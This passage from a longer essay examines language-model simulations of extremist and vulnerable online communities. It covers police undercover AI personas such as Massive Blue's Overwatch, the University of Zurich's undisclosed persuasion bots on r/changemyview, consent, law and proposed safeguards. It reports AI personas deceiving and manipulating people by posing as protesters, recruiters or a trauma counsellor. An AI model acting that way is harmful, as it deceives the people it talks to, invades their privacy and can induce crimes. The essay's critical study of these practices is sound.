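American police have already bought simulated radicals for use on real suspects. In April 2025, 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, based largely on public records, reported that departments near the Mexican border were paying a New York company called Massive Blue for Overwatch. The company advertised the product as "lifelike virtual agents" that would infiltrate criminal networks and talk to suspects by text message and on social media. The intended targets included suspected drug and human traffickers, "college protesters", and "radicalized" political activists.

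One persona in the company's material was a "radicalized" protester, a lonely, divorced, childless woman who liked baking and activism. Others were a college protester, an "external recruiter for protests", escorts and a pimp. Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* describes two more. The "honeypot", or bait for suspects, was a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, whose parents had come from Yemen. Jason was a shy 14-year-old boy of Ecuadorian descent who found it hard to talk to girls.

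The best-documented customer is Pinal County, Arizona. Liberty Nation, a conservative news site that summarised Wired's version of the story, reports that the contract cost $360,000. Criminal Legal News reports nearly half a million dollars and doesn't explain the difference. The state's Department of Public Safety paid for the contract with a grant meant for preventing human trafficking. The county was to receive round-the-clock monitoring of websites and social media, and up to 50 personas in three categories of investigation.

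404 Media reported that Overwatch had not led to any known arrests as of summer 2024. According to Criminal Legal News, the county's sheriff said there had been none after six months of use, though his office was following a lead in an arson case. The lack of known arrests leaves the public with no evidence that the product worked, but it does not prove that it failed, because investigations can take longer than six months and police may keep successes quiet.

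Officials and the company disclosed little about the programme. When Kevin Cavanaugh, one of the county supervisors, asked the sheriff's chief deputy to explain it, the deputy replied that the details were essentially trade secrets and that he did not want to "tip our hand to the bad guys". Mike McGraw, a co-founder of Massive Blue, told 404 Media that the company's main goal was to bring traffickers to justice and help their victims. He said disclosing proprietary information could jeopardise investigations and endanger victims. In *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*, Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, asked the county for its training materials and presentations on the product, and the county rejected the request. *New AI policing program could entrap innocent Americans*, an opinion column in The Blaze, argues that the state department that paid for the programme does not appear to have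 been told the specifics.

McGraw's reason for secrecy is a good reason to withhold the names and accounts of active personas, since a trafficker who recognised one could escape or hurt someone. It is a weaker reason to withhold how many people the personas contacted, how many of those people turned out to be suspects in a crime, and whether anyone tested the personas first.

The story has developed little since then. WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (August 2026) introduced an interview with Koebler about a company offering such personas to police departments across the country and whether they threaten constitutional protections for speech and protest. There appear to be no public reports of an arrest resulting from Overwatch or of an independent test of it.

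### When accuracy makes things worse

No public evidence shows whether Overwatch's "radicalized" protester resembles real ones, but many objections to it would apply either way. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked 404 Media what the personas were for other than violating protesters' rights, since he saw no reason to worry about college protesters. A perfectly realistic persona would make that violation worse, because more people would trust it and tell it private things.

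Police ran fake online personas before language models could. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025) describes how the Memphis Police Department used a Facebook account for an invented protester, "Bob Smith", to connect with local activists. An officer had to write Bob Smith's messages, but a model can write for 50 personas at once, so staff time limits this kind of deception much less than it once did.

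According to Criminal Legal News, Overwatch scans open social media for potential suspects before its personas contact anyone. Liberty Nation notes that none of the documents 404 Media saw explained how the company decides who is a suspect. If Overwatch looks for people who resemble an exaggerated portrait of a radical, most of the people it finds will be innocent, for the same reason as with the platform's detector. Officers who read the persona's description might also come to see a lonely woman who bakes and protests as a typical radical.

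The two kinds of harm can combine. Suppose a persona playing a protest recruiter is more aggressive than real organisers and suggests breaking windows. A student who would never have raised the idea replies "maybe" to avoid looking timid. The police now have a record of a student considering vandalism that an inaccurate persona suggested. The Blaze makes a related argument about entrapment, in which the authorities induce someone to commit a crime they would not otherwise have committed. A more accurate persona would be less likely to make the suggestion, but it would still deceive the student.

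### Harm to whole communities

A simulated survey can harm everyone in a community at once, whereas a detector or an undercover persona harms people one at a time. This is because whoever commissions the survey may treat the answers as the members' own. For example, a platform could treat a whole community as ill because of the model that scored 45 on an eating-disorder questionnaire, even though nobody had screened any of its members.

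Suppose 2% of a fringe forum's 5,000 members approve of violence, but a simulation estimates 20%. Police who believe the estimate will expect 1,000 dangerous people instead of 100. They may watch the whole forum, and its host platform may close it. The other 4,900 members would then lose a place to talk because of opinions they do not hold. Something similar could happen to most believers in a secret spraying programme, whose belief is false but gives the police no reason to investigate them.

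Cheng and colleagues link such errors to a longer history. They point out that writers and the media have used caricatures of groups to justify slavery, imperialism and war, and that ignoring the variety within demographic groups has contributed to medical misdiagnosis. Those examples concern groups defined by unchosen traits such as race or sex. People usually choose to join an extremist forum, and it is fair to judge them for what they say there, but not for what a model says when simulating them.

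An exaggerated simulation of people who oppose AI data centres could make ordinary objectors look like likely saboteurs, giving police a justification they lack for monitoring lawful opinions. Police already do such monitoring without simulations. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a law enforcement document showing that police scan social media for posts opposing data centres. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, found that police in Boston monitor social media broadly without specific policies to prevent bias.

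People who expect to be watched may also stop posting, and those who stop may not be the dangerous ones. Suppose a forum has 80 moderate members and 20 hostile ones. If news spreads that police personas are active there, half of the moderates might go quiet because they have jobs or visas to lose. Hostile members would then be 20 of the 60 people still posting, and their share would rise from 20% to 33%. A simulation trained on the new posts would show a more hostile forum, which could be used to justify more monitoring. Nobody appears to have measured whether Overwatch silenced anyone, and hostile members might be the first to leave instead. But anyone who retrains a simulation after a crackdown should check who has stopped posting.

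### Would human analysts do better?

Defenders of these simulations can reply that human analysts stereotype too, and the evidence partly supports them. In Baele's experiment, experts who did not know about the fakes failed to attribute about 14% of the genuine ISIS paragraphs to ISIS. People also fall back on clichés when they imitate a group they do not belong to, and a police analyst who has read only a forum's worst posts will probably overestimate how violent its members are.

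Different analysts make different mistakes. If ten forces each rely on their own analyst, one may exaggerate the danger from a forum while another underestimates it, and they can argue about it. If all ten buy the same simulation, they may all make the same error and take their agreement as confirmation. However, researchers can test a simulation for bias by running it thousands of times with small changes, which would be impractical with an analyst.

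A direct comparison could show whether analysts or simulations make more errors. Before a platform quarantines or bans a set of forums, analysts and a simulation would independently predict how many members will leave, how many will calm down and how many will post threats elsewhere. Researchers would then compare both sets of predictions with what happened, and with a simple forecast based on past quarantines and bans. They would need to count false alarms and missed threats separately, since an analyst who expects violence everywhere would miss no threats but raise many false alarms.

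The comparison should also include analysts who see the simulation before they answer, because most organisations would use it that way. If these analysts did worse than those working alone, the simulation would be doing harm even if its own forecasts were more accurate than the average analyst's. To test judgements about individuals, researchers would need people whose views they had established independently, such as through long interviews. Court records would not be enough, because they mostly cover people who acted on their views and leave out the peaceful members whom a caricature is most likely to misjudge.

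## Should such simulations be built, and under what rules?

An inaccurate simulation can harm innocent people, but going without one can also harm people, because a platform that cannot test a new rule on simulated members has to test it on real ones. The practical question is whether rules can keep most of the benefit and prevent the worst of the harm.

### The case for

Many people who discuss eating disorders online are ill, and a badly judged message could make them worse. *Towards Safer Online Spaces* (2024) tested interventions on conversations written by a language model so that nobody vulnerable had to take part. Barolo makes the same argument about social media in general, where platforms are under pressure to reduce polarisation and toxicity, but live experiments may hurt users and face legal and practical obstacles.

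This argument depends on the results carrying over to real people. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* compared its simulated users with real ones, who were toxic individuals rather than members of an extremist community. Less agreeable users were more toxic in both groups, but the correlation between agreeableness and toxicity was stronger in the simulation (−0.32) than among real users (−0.18). A moderation measure aimed at disagreeable users would therefore probably look more effective in the simulation than it would be in practice. Simulation also can't replace all testing on real people. It can narrow ten draft rules to the three without obvious faults, which spares users seven bad trials, but those three must still be tried on real users.

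Simulations also benefit researchers. People who interview neo-Nazis may receive threats, and reading hateful posts for months is distressing. Simulation reduces this exposure but doesn't end it, because someone still has to read real posts to check the simulated ones.

Some questions also can't be tested ethically on real groups. For example, researchers could not ethically send a risky message to members of a terrorist movement to see whether it made them more violent. *Ethical Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy brief from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), mentions attempts to test counter-narratives on "terrorist chatbots" instead. But without a real test for comparison, nobody knows what result the simulation should give, so simulations are hardest to check in the cases where the argument for using them is strongest.

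A partial solution is to start with a similar question whose answer is known, such as how activity changed after Reddit's past bans and quarantines.

### The case against

One objection is that a faithful simulation can produce propaganda. Chu and colleagues raise this concern about their own work on pro-anorexia communities. They expected their models to repeat harmful narratives and warned that malicious people could use the method to amplify those narratives. They chose to share their code only with researchers who had a legitimate purpose and asked for it openly.

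Restricting access is a good safeguard if it starts before release, because people had already copied GPT-4chan when Hugging Face removed it. Withholding a trained model keeps a finished tool out of circulation, which is more than withholding code does, since some people can write the code themselves. Many uses don't need a specially trained model. They can run a persona on a provider's servers, where only the persona's description could leak.

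Another worry is that cheap simulations will replace contact with real people. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) compared models with paid human viewers of short videos. The models showed some differences between age and gender groups that the human viewers did not, and flattened others. The study warns that organisations could use unvalidated simulations to bypass real participants. The OSCE brief says donors should not see generative AI mainly as a way to save resources, and that chatbots could take funding from programmes that help people leave extremism.

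Defenders can answer that many extremist communities have no fieldwork for simulation to replace. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a guide for researchers, accepts simulation for early exploration when participants are hard to recruit, provided that researchers later check the results with real members. This is a fair answer for a closed neo-Nazi forum, but a poor one for a charity that could interview twenty former members and chooses to simulate them instead. If enough organisations made that choice, there would soon be no recent data to check simulations against.

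The most serious objection is that such simulations may target people who have done nothing wrong. The OSCE warns that a biased chatbot could label a disproportionate number of people from a minority group as at risk of radicalisation. In countries with very broad definitions of extremism, the label could have legal consequences. Small Wars Journal's *AI and PCVE* (2026), summarising a United Nations guide, lists "mission creep" among the risks, where a tool bought for one purpose gradually acquires others.

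This objection counts heavily against simulations that single out real people, but much less against those with a narrow purpose that doesn't involve real accounts. Teachers can practise a conversation with a simulated recruiter without accusing anybody, but using a simulation to help select accounts for investigation does mean accusing real people. Police have already bought personas to use on "college protesters".

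### Does consent matter if the members are hostile?

Hardly any members of simulated communities have agreed to be simulated. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* objects that training turns people's words into statistical patterns for a purpose far from the one those words originally served. It recommends that researchers work with members of vulnerable groups to write prompts, interpret results and decide what the simulation is for.

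That advice suits a support forum better than a white supremacist one. If researchers needed permission from an extremist forum's moderators, the moderators could veto any study that might embarrass them. Journalists and historians write about hostile movements without asking permission, so it would be odd to require it only for simulation.

The posts are often public, and many ethics boards treat this as decisive. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of online health communities, used an existing public dataset and did not need formal approval under its board's guidelines. The researchers still removed identifying details and paraphrased every excerpt so that readers could not trace the original author.

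Their caution was sensible, because an approved study of public posts can still upset people. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper whose authors withdrew it after complaints, some from people with experience of its subject. They had reported ethical approval, and the lead author, Minna Lyons, apologised for the distress. Simulation adds the risk that a trained model will reveal sentences that a careful researcher would have paraphrased. Most of the generated tweets that CommunityLM's makers checked were copies of real ones.

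Hostile people still need such protection, partly because researchers cannot tell in advance who is hostile. In Huang's study, most of the people who spread one of the hateful posts supported the group it attacked. Members may also change their views. Someone who leaves a neo-Nazi forum at 25 can delete their old posts, but a model trained on those posts will still write the way that person used to.

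Members of hostile forums have only a weak claim to veto a simulation of their community, but they have a strong claim not to be identified or misrepresented. Simulating a whole forum without consent is defensible if independent reviewers approve it and the output does not expose individuals. Simulating one identifiable member is much harder to defend. Pro-anorexia communities deserve more caution than hostile forums, because their members are often ill and their beliefs do not threaten outsiders. Researchers who simulate them could at least consult people who have recovered.

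### The Zurich experiment

The moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, distinguished studying a community from secretly joining it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI to take part in the forum's debates without telling anyone. According to The Decoder, the bots wrote 1,783 comments, some while posing as invented people such as a trauma counsellor.

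The moderators complained to the university but did not object to all research on their forum. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its members. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers, but that the Zurich team had crossed a line by not asking first and by "actively manipulating members of the subreddit".

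The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university first responded that the project had produced important insights at minimal risk. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, disagreed, saying that deceiving people without their consent is not low risk. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University pointed to the damage to users' trust that they are arguing with a person. The forum depends on that trust, and checking individual comments could not protect it.

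Research may sometimes involve deception. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst explained that a committee may waive consent only if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth the risk. The researchers must tell participants about the deception as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Research inside a community also needs permission from whoever is in charge of it, which on Reddit means the moderators.

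By these tests, the invented trauma counsellor probably took the study out of the low-risk category, as Hurst said. She admitted that a committee might not have foreseen that persona. A simulation run on a downloaded archive does much better on these tests, because everyone who talks to it knows what it is.

An undisclosed simulated extremist would fail more clearly than the Zurich bots did. Its comments could push a reader towards violence, which is not an everyday risk, and the other members' hostility increases that risk. The difficulty of getting their moderators' permission therefore doesn't strengthen the case for deception.

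*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) sets out ways to run online experiments when individual consent is impractical. Researchers can ask the community as a whole for consent, publish a notice or seek a waiver from an independent board. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Zurich experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but they also defend open experiments on platforms.

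The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published. Reddit's top lawyer said the company was considering legal action. A university spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the ethics committee intended to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with communities beforehand.

A simulation can raise privacy problems even if it is never deployed. Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, was concerned about reports that the researchers had profiled some users. A simulation that builds one persona for each real user also profiles people.

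### What else could answer the question?

Former members can explain why people join, what they say in private and why they themselves left. The OSCE notes that researchers consider them credible messengers, which is another reason to involve them in prevention. But because they left, they know less about those who stayed, and they may now remember their own past differently.

Archived posts show what members really did. If a researcher wants to know how a forum will react to a quarantine, records of past quarantines are better evidence than any simulated member. But archived posts cannot show how people would respond to an untried rule.

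Better access to data would add to this evidence. The United Nations Development Programme's *From Pilots to Practice* draws on projects in seven of the agency's country offices that used online data to prevent violent extremism. It also reports structural, technical and ethical difficulties, so using real data does not avoid privacy problems. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study certain risks. The rule does not cover small extremist forums, although many of their members also use the large platforms.

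For forecasting, statistical models are often the best alternative to language model simulations. Huang considers it an open question whether language model agents reproduce hateful cascades better than simpler methods, and fixed rules did better on some of Huang's measures. Statistical models are also safer because a thief could not use them to write recruitment messages. But they cannot be used to explore how a draft rule might be misunderstood, as simulated community members can.

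These methods work best on different parts of a problem. Past records could suggest how many members will leave after a quarantine, and former members could explain why. Researchers could then use a simulation to look for ways members might misread the quarantine notice. It would be a mistake to use the simulation for all three questions just because it produces fluent answers to each.

### The rules that already exist

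University ethics boards exist to protect human participants. In the United States, federal rules define a human subject as a living person whom researchers interact with or about whom they obtain identifiable private information. A model isn't a living person and a public post usually isn't private, so a simulated extremist forum can fall outside review altogether. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* proposes that boards ask four further questions:

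- Is simulation suitable for this question and this group?
- What checks with real people does it need?
- How will the researchers avoid misleading readers?
- Could the work harm the people it simulates?

It is unclear how often ethics boards review such projects. Retraction Watch cites a 2021 study in which only 13.9% of the papers examined mentioned ethics review, though some researchers may have had approval and not reported it. A University of Southern California board did approve the data collection for *Safer for Whom?* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to people with eating disorders. The researchers used invented user profiles instead of real ones and withheld their test questions, which might have distressed vulnerable readers.

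Terrorism law can apply to the training material. Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. The law expressly accepts academic research and journalism as excuses. A charity or software company may also have a reasonable excuse, but would have to argue for it. Most forum posts contain insults and grievances rather than instructions, so this offence would cover only a small part of most archives. OSCE asks whether prevention groups may lawfully collect terrorist content in their own countries, and who would be responsible if a chatbot trained on it broke the law. It says most legislation has not caught up with these questions.

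Hall recommended that the British government consider a new racial hatred offence, which Computer Weekly reports would cover making a program "specifically designed to stir up hatred". He admitted that this purpose would be hard to prove. The maker of a simulated neo-Nazi could say that the aim was to imitate hatred, not to spread it. A written statement of purpose and a record of who had access would help a court distinguish an honest researcher from someone using research as an excuse.

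European data protection law gives extra protection to information about political opinions, religion and health, which is much of what an extremist or pro-anorexia forum contains. There are exceptions for research and for information that people have clearly made public themselves. Even then, an organisation needs a lawful reason to use the posts and may not keep personal data indefinitely. Removing usernames may not be enough to protect people's identities. Chu and colleagues warn that someone could identify an author by piecing together details from several tweets.

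Model providers' usage policies commonly forbid content that promotes terrorism or hatred, but these policies are contracts with customers, not laws. A provider can close the account of someone who breaks them on its servers, but it cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded. A broad ban can also obstruct legitimate work, since a classifier developer and a propagandist may ask for very similar text. To tell them apart, the provider needs to know what the text is for, and a customer's own account of that is weak evidence.

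### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

The OSCE brief is the most cautious of the recent guides. It finds the benefits of generative AI in preventing extremism largely unproven, and advises organisations not to use it until they have reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It recommends small pilots, internal policies and benchmarks to test, for example, whether a model can distinguish non-violent extremism from incitement to terrorism. No agreed benchmark exists yet. The brief also does not cover police tools for surveillance and monitoring, which are among the uses most likely to hurt people.

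The United Nations Office of Counter-Terrorism published its own practice guide in February 2026. *PVE Day*, the UN page announcing its launch, describes a workbook with a risk assessment template and a checklist on human rights and ethics. According to Small Wars Journal, the guide lists testing narratives among the suitable uses of AI and calls for a written risk assessment before use, continuous human oversight and audits. Fewer than a quarter of the 120 practitioners surveyed for the guide, from 45 countries, were using AI, so there is still time to set rules before habits form. However, organisations are not legally required to follow the guide.

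Czerwinsky and Macdonald's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (VOX-Pol, 2026) addresses extremists' own use of AI rather than simulations of extremists. They want developers to test models separately for different kinds of extremism, publish the results and share warnings with platforms and researchers. Their reason for separate tests, that extremist movements differ, also applies to simulations. An earlier post in the same series (2026) found that jihadist groups' AI images largely avoided gore and human faces, while the extreme right made jokey memes of mass murderers. A persona that passes as a member of one movement may be a poor imitation of another, and a generic "extremist" persona may not resemble members of either.

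None of this amounts to a settled set of rules. In September, Millar (2026) wrote in *The Challenge and the Potential Promise of AI* that significant work remained on safeguards for practitioners who want to use AI responsibly.

### Conditions for each kind of use

The arguments on both sides support six conditions, three of which are the same for every use. The organisation should write down the simulation's purpose, including which group it is simulating and what it will not use the simulation for. It should keep any model trained on extremist posts, and any realistic propaganda it produces, away from the public. Nobody outside the project should talk to the simulation without knowing what it is.

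The other three are a test passed beforehand, human review and an end date, and they depend on the use.

| Use | Test to pass first | What people should review | When to retest or retire it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training staff | Former members and practitioners agree that it reacts realistically to good and bad technique | What trainees have concluded about real members | When the group's language or tactics change |
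| Testing chatbots | Experts find the simulated user's messages plausible | A sample of whole conversations and their scores | When the model behind the simulated user changes |
| Training classifiers | The classifier works on recent real posts, including coded ones | Flagged posts, before any penalty | When accuracy on new posts falls |
| Forecasting reactions to rules or messages | It beats a simple forecast on past events | The decision, alongside other evidence | When real results arrive |

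A simulation that only looks for loopholes in a draft rule can skip the forecasting test.

Human review is not enough on its own. The Zurich researchers checked every comment for harmful sentences, but the main wrong was the deception behind the comments. An end date also matters because test results go out of date. Slang changes, members leave, and a provider may update a model without telling its users. A persona that passed in January could behave differently in June even if nobody changed its description.

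Organisations have adopted some of these conditions, but apparently never all six together.

| Condition | In use somewhere | Only proposed or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Chu and colleagues ask people who want their code to show a legitimate purpose | A written risk assessment before every use, as in the UN guide |
| Test beforehand | Experts review the Elevate benchmark's scenarios | Shared benchmarks, as OSCE recommends |
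| Closed access | *Safer for Whom?* withholds its test questions | Registration before anyone downloads an extremist model |
| No undisclosed contact | Reddit bans misleading impersonation | Coordination with communities before experiments, as Zurich's committee intends |
| Human review | People score some of the replies in Elevate | Continuous oversight, as in the UN guide |
| End date | Data protection law limits how long organisations keep personal data | A fixed date for retesting or deleting a simulation |

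The European Union's AI Act goes further than Reddit's rule, since it generally requires chatbots to make clear that they are not human. But it exempts systems that the law authorises for investigating crime, provided there are safeguards. People under investigation, who have the most to lose from talking to an undisclosed chatbot, may therefore not be entitled to know that it is one.

For that reason, undercover personas need stricter rules than those in the table. No accuracy test could justify them, since a more realistic persona only deceives people more effectively. A police force should need specific grounds to suspect the person it contacts, approval from someone outside the investigation, and a complete record of what the persona said first. A court could then see whether the suspect or the software had suggested the crime.
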